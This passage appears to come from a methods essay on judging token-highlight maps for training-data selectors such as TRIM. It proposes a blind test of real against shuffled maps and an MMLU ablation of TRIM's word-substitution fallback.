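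Asking readers to judge maps without knowing the method takes the least computation. They could see a training example's real map beside one with shuffled scores and pick the one that fits the task better. The examples should be a random sample, shown with a common colour scale. If readers pick the real map no more often than chance, the highlighting doesn't support even the first of the evaluator's claims. Picking it more often would show that the real map looks more appropriate than a shuffled one, but the other three claims would still need their own tests.

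### What inspection is good for

Developers who inspect tokens can reply that they use the words to find faults and get ideas, not as proof, and that they then test those ideas by retraining. This is a good reason to look, and it has worked. Yu and colleagues found the problem with their loss by looking at token scores, and retraining confirmed that the correction helped. Jiao and colleagues examined the top 100 examples that each method had flagged as toxic and found many refusals among them.

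Highlighted words are more useful for finding faults in a selector than for confirming that it works. If a selector for maths problems gives its highest scores to chat-formatting markers or copyright notices, a quick look may reveal a mistake in the code. Sensible highlights don't rule out such a mistake, because the pool and the target examples contain sensible words anyway. Odd highlights aren't enough to reject a selector either. If its examples repeatedly beat random, keyword and length-matched selections, they are useful training data, even if nobody can explain the highlights.

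The printed examples in TRIM suggest one such hypothesis. The fallback replaces "players" with "games", "costs" with "bill" and "paid" with "bought". The words in each pair are related more by topic than by meaning, so the fallback may help TRIM identify examples that cover related topics in different words. To test this, one could replace each unseen word with a randomly chosen fingerprinted word and check whether accuracy on MMLU falls back towards the 44.79% that TRIM reached without the fallback.
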